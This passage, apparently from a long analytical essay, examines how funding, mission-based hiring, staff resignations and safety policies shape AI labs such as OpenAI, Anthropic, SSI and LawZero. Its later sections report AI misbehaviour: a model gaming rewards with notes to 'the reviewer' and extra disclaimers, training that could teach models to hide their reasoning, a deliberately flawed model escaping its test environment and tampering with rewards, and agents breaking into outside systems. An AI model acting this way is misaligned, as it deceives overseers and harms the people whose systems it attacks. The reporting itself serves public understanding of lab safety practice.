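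LawZero's government money would last almost 11 years at $20 million a year, the rate at which LawZero expected to spend its first funding. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in 181 days, or about $54 million a day, which would use up LawZero's government money in four days.

LawZero doesn't need to spend as much as Anthropic, because a guardrail doesn't have to be the largest model in the world. But it does want to test its ideas at scale. The commitment from Canada and Germany will pay for computing in Canada, more researchers and an office in Berlin, according to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money is unlikely to last anywhere near 11 years.

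Governments don't expect a share of the profits, but they have their own aims. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help build AI "on Canadian terms". LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, yet two governments are now its largest known funders. So far their aims seem to affect where LawZero puts its computers more than what it studies. A future government could be less interested in safety, or more interested in a national rival to American AI.

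### The compute that OpenAI promised to safety

A rich lab can still leave its safety researchers short of compute. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team had four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team never received the share of computing power it had been promised. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, though it was using much less than that share. Leike, who had just resigned, said publicly that his team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a "backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team after he and Sutskever left.

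Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's account supports their main claim. The refusals also fit Amodei's example, since ChatGPT had become very popular and serving its users required the same chips. The team's work had no customers, so nobody could point to lost sales when the team was refused chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly. The 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023, and it wasn't clear whether the team would get that amount every year or spread over all four. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled this every year, roughly the growth Amodei gives for the industry, it would have 4,000 units over four years. The team would get 2% of that total if it received 20 units every year, or 0.5% if it received 20 units altogether.

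The nonprofit board's legal control of OpenAI didn't secure the chips either. The board was in charge when the company made the promise, and Sutskever sat on it for the team's first four months. Directors can choose a chief executive and approve a budget, but managers decide day to day which project gets the next thousand chips. Such a promise would be easier to enforce if it covered a share of all future compute and the lab published how much the safety team used.

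LawZero's researchers don't have this problem, because no product team can take their chips. But a commercial lab that kept even a modest promise to its safety researchers could give them far more compute than a nonprofit could. Anthropic, for example, could match LawZero's entire government commitment with 2.2% of what it spent on research computing in half a year. A commercial lab would also be using much of the rest of its compute to make AI more capable.

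### Conjecture, a small lab that needed revenue

Conjecture, a London start-up, tried to pay for safety research with venture capital and product revenue. Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2, founded it in 2022 with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Its backers included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Gross later co-founded SSI. The founders said they would keep control of the company and that a separate team would build products on existing language models. They hoped these products would pay for research without advancing AI capabilities.

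Conjecture's early research was largely about how language models work internally and how they behave. In early 2023 its founders proposed a different programme, cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps people can follow and have limits people can predict. Around the same time, Conjecture offered a transcription tool called Verbalize.

The need for revenue led some of the staff to work on the transcription tool, which does little for safety. It is less clear whether it changed the research. The founders gave safety reasons for cognitive emulation, and doubts about whether researchers could understand large models in time were common then. But a company could also sell an understandable system that does office work, while it usually can't sell a paper about the inside of somebody else's model. The founders may have chosen the new programme for its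 safety benefits and still found it easier to justify because it could make money.

According to an anonymous critique on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety. Its founders controlled the company and had the right to put safety first, but they still needed money for salaries. For a small company, running out of money can be a more immediate threat than an investor's vote. Anthropic could survive a bad year on its savings, while a start-up with a few dozen employees might have only a few months to find a customer or a new investor.

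### The price of avoiding products

SSI and LawZero have shown that a lab can do serious research for at least a year or two without selling anything, though they have had much less money than Anthropic. The table shows how long their funding would last if they spent $54 million a day, as Anthropic did on research computing in early 2026.

| Funding | Amount | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
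| LawZero's first funding | $30 million | 13 hours |
| LawZero's government commitment, if paid in full | About $216 million | 4 days |
| SSI's 2024 and 2025 rounds | $3 billion | 8 weeks |
| The same rounds plus $5 billion from Nvidia, the reported figure | $8 billion | 5 months |

How much this matters depends on the research. A lab can check a proof or try an unusual training method on a small budget, and customers might only interrupt that work. SSI therefore gave up fairly little by avoiding products while it was looking for a promising idea, but it needed Nvidia once it thought it had found one.

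If SSI's method needs as much compute as Anthropic's, SSI will have to raise about $19.4 billion a year. At its $32 billion valuation, it would have to sell new investors 38% of the company to fund one year. If it raised the same amount the next year and its valuation before the new money was still $32 billion, today's owners would be left with 39%. It could sell a smaller share if its research impressed investors enough to raise the valuation, as happened in 2025. Otherwise, if the new shares carried ordinary votes, funding two years without a customer would give the new investors most of the votes.

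## Whether hiring for mission keeps a lab to its purpose

New investors could outvote SSI's founders, but they would still depend on the people who do the research. A lab might therefore stay closer to its purpose if it hires people who share that purpose and would refuse to work against it. SSI and Anthropic both say they choose staff partly on this basis.

### What the labs look for

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had ten employees when Reuters interviewed its founders in September 2024 (Business Day, 2024). Daniel Gross, then chief executive, said they spent hours checking whether candidates had "good character", and cared more about extraordinary ability than credentials or experience. He liked people who wanted to do the work and were "not interested in the scene, in the hype". SSI still advertises on its homepage for a "lean" team that will focus on superintelligence "and nothing else".

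An honest, modest and hard-working researcher may still think the risks of AI are small, so hiring for good character doesn't ensure concern about safety. SSI's criteria probably exclude people who want fame or a quick product, which makes sense for a lab that expects to sell nothing for years. But SSI hasn't said how it judges character, or whether it asks candidates what they would do if a manager told them to skip a test.

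Anthropic puts more emphasis on the mission. In its published values, it tells staff to put the mission first and to start a race to the top on safety. Its application form has included a short essay on why candidates want to work there. In early 2025 Anthropic told candidates not to use AI for the essay, because it wanted to learn about their own interest in the company. That summer it began letting them polish their written answers with AI.

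OpenAI also uses its mission to recruit, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has distanced himself from the safety researchers who once made up much of its staff. He said in a New Yorker interview, quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety. A company whose chief executive says this will probably attract different applicants from one that asks for an essay about its mission.

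### How staff could restrain managers

Staff who care about safety can resist a bad decision from inside the lab. Managers can't check everything, so they rely on an engineer to report a strange test result the day before a launch, and on a team leader to ask for another week. A board or an attorney general usually learns about a problem only if somebody inside has noticed it and thought it worth reporting.

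Staff can also leave. Good AI researchers are scarce, and they take years of experience with them. If they explain their reasons in public, they may put off recruits and customers too. The threat of resignations can influence managers even if nobody resigns, as long as they expect that people would.

But the threat is weak unless many people act together. Larch, the invented lab from earlier, stood to lose $900 million in sales by testing a model for three more months. Suppose replacing a researcher costs Larch $5 million in recruitment, pay and lost time. If twelve people resign over a rushed release, replacing them costs $60 million, so the company still gains by releasing early. It would take 180 resignations to cancel the $900 million. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which gave them this kind of power, but they used it to bring back their chief executive.

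### Why caring about the mission may not be enough

People who leave on principle can make the next bad decision easier. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so it loses the members most likely to complain. A lab that replaces them with people who care less will face fewer objections next time.

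Shares that gain value as the lab grows are another problem, and hiring altruists doesn't solve it. Anthropic has matched some of the shares that employees give to charity, so an employee who plans to give away everything can do more good, by their own standards, if the share price rises. That employee may find it harder to dismiss the financial argument for a launch than someone who wants the money for themselves.

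Candidates also learn what interviewers want to hear. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lab, and 200 of them would give something up for safety. If 90% of those 200 and 40% of the others pass the interview, 180 of the 500 who pass are sincere. That is 36%, compared with 20% if the lab chose at random. But if the others study the company's essays and 80% of them pass, only 180 of 820 are sincere, or 22%, so the interview barely helps. The more a lab publishes about its values, the easier it is to prepare for such an interview.

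Mowshowitz worried that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices just to fit in, and that worry applies even more to what they tell Anthropic itself. A better test would be what people have already given up, such as a well-paid job they left over a safety concern. Few applicants will have had the chance to make such a sacrifice, and accepting a job at Anthropic is no longer much of one.

Sincere staff may still agree with one another too much. Anthropic's strategy assumes that a careful lab should be at the frontier. People who reject this are unlikely to apply, so the company can end up hiring mostly people who are frightened of AI and still think they should build it quickly. Few of them would ask whether to train a model, though they might argue well about how to test it. Bengio has appealed to safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. If that worked, the labs would lose some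 of the few people who do ask whether to train a model.

### Leaving OpenAI to start a rival

In the best-known departure, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. OpenAI said it supported the move, and that the group had said their project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

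It is hard to identify a decision OpenAI changed because Anthropic's founders left. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years later, and some of the people most likely to have argued for waiting were at Anthropic by then. Their departure created a competitor, which influenced OpenAI's safety policy in a way they might not have managed from inside. But if the false rumour about Anthropic hurried ChatGPT's launch, competition from Anthropic also put OpenAI under more pressure to release.

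### The departures of 2024 and the right to explain them

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his public complaint that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. According to Fortune (2025), he also wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders. The New Yorker later reported that his team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, mostly on its oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%.

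Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Within two weeks OpenAI announced a safety and security committee of its board that included Altman. But it had also closed Leike's team. Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar work, so the field kept his research, while OpenAI lost one of its most senior internal critics.

Others left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of human-level AI had left by August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to human-level AI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing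 influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused so that he would stay free to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The terms made resignation a weaker check on managers, because the public and future recruits learn very little from a resignation without an explanation.

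After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked all advanced AI companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. The group argued that, without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

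Anthropic also had some non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 one of its co-founders wrote that people who had signed them could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. Hiring for mission did not prevent Anthropic from using these agreements, although the company seems to have used them much less widely than OpenAI did.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024, and the company broke up his team. In 2019 he had worried about the new for-profit arm, partly because OpenAI's nonprofit status had attracted him. He was reassured that so many colleagues had already raised the same concern, because he thought the outcome would depend on culture. He was relying on the kind of people who joined OpenAI to keep it to its purpose, and many of them left before he did.

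### Robinson and the culture of a much larger OpenAI

OpenAI's disputes in early 2026 had more to do with products. CNN (2026) reported that a researcher resigned over "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee and denied any connection with issues she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell which account is right, so her dismissal is poor evidence about how OpenAI treats dissent.

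In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wants AI labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants and thinks OpenAI moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care.

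Robinson mainly objected to iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, but it is not known to have changed anything because he left.

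According to the essay, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. The company had about 770 staff in November 2023 and, judging by LinkedIn profiles, about 10,500 in July 2026. Even if nobody had left, the 2023 staff would make up only about 7% of the later total. LinkedIn counts are rough, but a lab growing this fast can lose its original culture without any of its early employees changing their minds. Anthropic, with about 5,600 people by the same measure, has the same problem.

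### Leaving labs that hire for mission

Gross, who had described SSI's character test to Reuters, left the company in June 2025 to join Meta. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI, and that he had refused but Gross "in some sense said yes". He added that Gross had gained a lot of money he could spend soon, and that no one else had left SSI for Meta. Gross wrote warmly about his SSI team and did not cite safety as a reason for leaving.

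Sutskever took over as chief executive, and SSI kept to its plan. If his account is right, SSI's staff stayed together despite an unusually tempting offer, which is some evidence for careful hiring. But SSI was small, and its shares could be worth far more if it succeeded. The people who stayed may have done so out of loyalty to the mission or to Sutskever, or because they hoped to become very rich.

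Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the same month. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, left Anthropic and the industry on 8 September. Fortune (2026) reported that his post about leaving had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's.

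Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so he could compare them. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. On his account, Anthropic succeeded in hiring people who take the danger seriously, but that did not stop them from racing.

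In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the researcher considered Anthropic's safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, and thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He was not accusing Anthropic of faking the work. He also told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He sometimes noticed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

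Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from its valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. This makes his sincerity easy to believe. But he had seen much less of Anthropic than Robinson had of OpenAI, which limits what he could know about how the company usually works.

Two senior colleagues agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees of AI developers tend to be more worried the more senior they are. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible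 competitors.

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, although the company had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying afterwards that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and concludes that the two had never disagreed about the facts. That seems right, and it shows why hiring people with the correct beliefs may not restrain a lab. Coxon and Amodei could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether Anthropic should keep going.

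Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. His stated reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Before the resignation, Anthropic had already promised to say more in the coming weeks about slowing development. Coxon may have affected the timing or tone, but Anthropic would probably have announced something like this anyway.

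*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. This is a good example of one lab publicly matching another's safety practice, but Altman was responding to a rival chief executive, not to a resignation. The publicity didn't obviously hurt Anthropic either, since its record share offering went ahead ten weeks after Coxon left.

### Who stays

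Labs that hire for mission should lose fewer people to higher offers, and Anthropic does seem to keep more of its staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, estimated in its 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also estimated that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

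SignalFire uses the same data to choose investments and help start-ups recruit, so it benefits when people find its figures interesting. The estimates rest on job histories that workers post online, which can be late or incomplete. The estimates also cover people who joined by early 2023, when Anthropic was tiny, so they can't show whether the thousands it has hired since will behave the same way.

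DeepMind retained staff almost as well as Anthropic without promising to put safety before products, so high retention doesn't require a mission of that kind. Anthropic's staff also had a strong financial reason to stay while their shares rose rapidly. When Meta tried to hire Anthropic's researchers in 2025 with enormous offers, Amodei said that many had refused and that Anthropic would not raise individual salaries to match. Some probably did stay for the mission, but Amodei had an obvious interest in giving that impression.

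Retention is also an awkward measure of integrity, because a lab whose employees resign on principle will look worse than one whose employees keep quiet. Anthropic's high retention may partly reflect OpenAI's troubles, since some safety researchers who lost confidence in OpenAI moved to Anthropic. If so, mission hiring has partly sorted existing safety researchers among the labs, strengthening Anthropic's safety culture and weakening OpenAI's. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's culture is relatively strong but still inadequate.

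### The employees' letter

Staff can also act together without leaving. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several rival labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down.

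An early copy of the open letter had 1,171 names, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the total later passed 1,300. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Sutskever. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn for the number of staff.

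| Company | Signatures on the first evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to have signed as OpenAI's. This fits Coxon's comparison, and we would expect it if Anthropic hires more people who worry about AI. But Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had also signed, so signing carried little risk for its staff and might even have looked good. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people. Most employees at every company had not signed by that evening, though many may not have heard about it yet.

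The request was modest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that it didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause. Nate Soares complained that the wording played down the danger, while Mowshowitz thought this was necessary to get so many important people to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment, saying he hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

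### Did the letter change what managers did?

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, which suggests that its signers were asking for something the companies' managers already wanted. Neither company had to give up anything to endorse it. Anthropic pointed out that it had made much the same case in research published in June. OpenAI said only that the world might need to slow AI development at some point.

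Slowing everyone can also suit a leading company, because each lab would spend less on the race and the leader could keep its place. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was winning and preparing to sell shares. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. These motives make the endorsements weaker evidence that staff had changed anyone's mind, though they don't make the concern insincere.

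Some evidence points the other way. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the letter. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asks whether the pauses were a success for the letter. But both companies had just discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which was reason enough to stop and investigate. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

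The letter probably did more to show people what others believed. A researcher who privately favoured slowing down could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and rivals would at least prepare to do so. Managers could see it too, and Amodei took the name of his September plan from the letter. Knowing this makes a slowdown easier to negotiate later, because nobody has to be the first to admit wanting one.

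A letter that managers dislike is a harder test of what staff can do. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were opposing something their own managers might do. Both companies also select less openly for mission than Anthropic does, which suggests that people can object on principle without having passed a values interview.

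### What hiring can be shown to do

No lab has published a test of its own hiring criteria. Anthropic could run one by comparing interviewers' original scores for commitment to the mission with what people did later, such as reporting a fault or asking to delay a launch. It would need to include some people it hired despite low scores to tell whether the scores predicted anything. Even a good result would show only that the interview predicts how individuals behave, and managers could still overrule them.

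There is fairly good evidence so far that hiring affects what staff believe. Coxon noticed a difference between two labs, and the signatures also support this conclusion. Hubinger and Marks also said publicly, while still working at Anthropic, that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. Such statements are valuable to outsiders, who depend on insiders for much of what they know about the labs.

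The evidence that such beliefs change a lab's decisions is much weaker. OpenAI's withdrawal of its non-disparagement terms is the clearest change that followed from a departure, and it took a journalist's report as well as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. None of these resignations is known to have stopped a training run or a release. Staff may have prevented some bad decisions before anyone outside heard of them, but outsiders can't credit hiring for that unless the labs publish those cases.

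## How much safety review slows research

A researcher who asks for another week of testing has a stronger case if the company has already promised in writing not to go ahead without it. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such promises in their safety policies, which also set out when they would stop developing a model. They have since loosened those rules. Yet in 2026 both companies paused some of their work, and they published enough about the pauses to give a rough idea of how much safety review slows research.

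### How the policies tie capabilities to safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed a limited ability to act autonomously. Each level had its own rules for protecting a model's weights and releasing the model. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the safeguards ready, the company would pause training.

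OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, worked in a similar way. The company rated models low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower.

Anthropic said it would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that includes improvements in training methods as well as increases in computing power. OpenAI said it would test after every twofold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, Anthropic would test about every seven months and OpenAI about every three and a half. Such a schedule need not slow research much. The promise to stop could slow it far more, because a lab would have to wait as long as it took to put the safeguards in place.

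Many other companies made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. In practice, the thresholds have usually led to extra safeguards without a halt. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 rules to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready, so the launch went ahead. The policy clearly affected the product, but outsiders can't tell whether it affected the launch date.

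### How the rules on stopping changed

| Date | Company | When development must stop | When the company may loosen the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | When a model reaches a level whose safeguards aren't ready | In an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | When a model still rates critical after safeguards | No exception for rivals |
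| October 2024 | Anthropic | When a model needs stronger security than the company has | If a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | When a model reaches Critical without sufficient safeguards | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | A delay, if Anthropic leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | The duty applies only while Anthropic thinks it leads |

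The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept only two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI would release a model that reached High only after sufficiently reducing the risk. A model that reached Critical would also need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI had no plans to release it.

The clause on rivals was new for OpenAI. Before loosening its requirements, the company would confirm that a rival's release had changed the risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote six months earlier, reasoning that its model would add little danger if another company's was already out.

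That reasoning makes sense for a single lab, but if every lab adopts it, the least careful developer of a comparable model sets the standard that all the others only have to beat. In the race model, too, the follower's willingness to cut corners limited how safe the leader could be. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders advises on safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. So most of the people who judge whether a rival has changed the risk would lose sales by waiting.

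Anthropic went further in February 2026, replacing its promise to stop training with promises to implement safeguards and publish its safety evaluations, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The games site Attack of the Fanboy reported that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Supporters of the change inside the company also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

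Anthropic's new promise to delay has two conditions, and Anthropic decides whether each is met. If two labs are level and the danger is severe, a rule like this would not require either to stop, because neither is clearly leading. Each lab is also under the most pressure to hurry in that situation.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan in September that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify. The 2023 commitment came closer to that, because anyone could compare a model's test results with the safeguards the company had promised. Anthropic could reply that a promise it would break under pressure was worth little, and that withdrawing it openly was more honest. But the company gave up a rule that its staff and trustees could have quoted to its managers.

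Some of these promises now have legal counterparts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the company must do under laws such as the European Union's AI Act. The older framework covers its voluntary practices, which OpenAI can change at any time.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Microsoft had already put a version into its Bing search engine in February, which shortened the public's wait by about a month.

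The next well-documented review, of OpenAI's GPT-4o, was much faster. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to keep a May launch date. The newspaper's sources said the company had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

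OpenAI has also described a much longer testing period for GPT-4o. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it says that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of the model for several months before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because these testers worked with unfinished versions, while the week in the Post's report was for final checks. Testing early versions shows people where to look for problems, but a model can gain abilities late in training that only tests of a near-final version will find.

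In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. With just one week of testing before release, they would have found those capabilities about seven weeks after the release.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible, since a lab can run thousands of automated tests overnight. But these tests mostly look for failures that somebody has already thought of, and the late discovery about GPT-4 was one nobody had anticipated. Comparing later models with GPT-4 may also be a little unfair, because GPT-4 was a large jump from anything the public had used, and a smaller step may need less testing. The shrinking schedules are therefore good evidence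 of product pressure, but they don't show how much risk that pressure added. There is no similar series of figures for Anthropic, so these cases can't show whether a lab with a stronger safety promise tests for longer.

By 2026 the length of pre-launch testing had become a poorer measure of review, because labs were adding checks at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. OpenAI aspires to a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate precautions for research, use by its own staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one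 stage to the next.

### What the labs paused in 2026

| When | What stopped | How long | Trigger | What continued | After an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic threw away recent reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview | 3 days of training | The model was learning to game its rewards | Training from an earlier saved version | No |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks | About a month | Faulty tasks were outpacing review | Testing and repair of existing tasks | No |
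| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some hacking tests | Several weeks | Claude broke into real computer systems | Lower-risk training and product releases | Yes |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Yes |
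| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A model got out of a restricted environment | Services for customers | Yes |
| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least 6 weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment | Other research | No |
| Announced 30 November | General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Open-ended | Safeguards against misuse needed to improve | Sales of existing models | No |
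| Announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for Anthropic's capabilities research | 14 days per model | A trial of a speed limit | Research with older models | No |

The two spring pauses became public only at the end of August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Earning rewards this way, without doing what the trainers wanted, is known as reward hacking. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier and changed the tasks.

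The April freeze was a bigger interruption. Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff and software could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded the model for the content of its written reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it was thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use because they were broken or a model could cheat at them. So review had hardly slowed this part of the research before April.

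Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks to find out what effects such tasks can have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own rewards, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree in the hacking simulations. Given these results, a month of checking seems a small delay. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to check, since customers don't want a model that cheats at its work, so the freeze is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety alone.

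### Pauses that followed an incident

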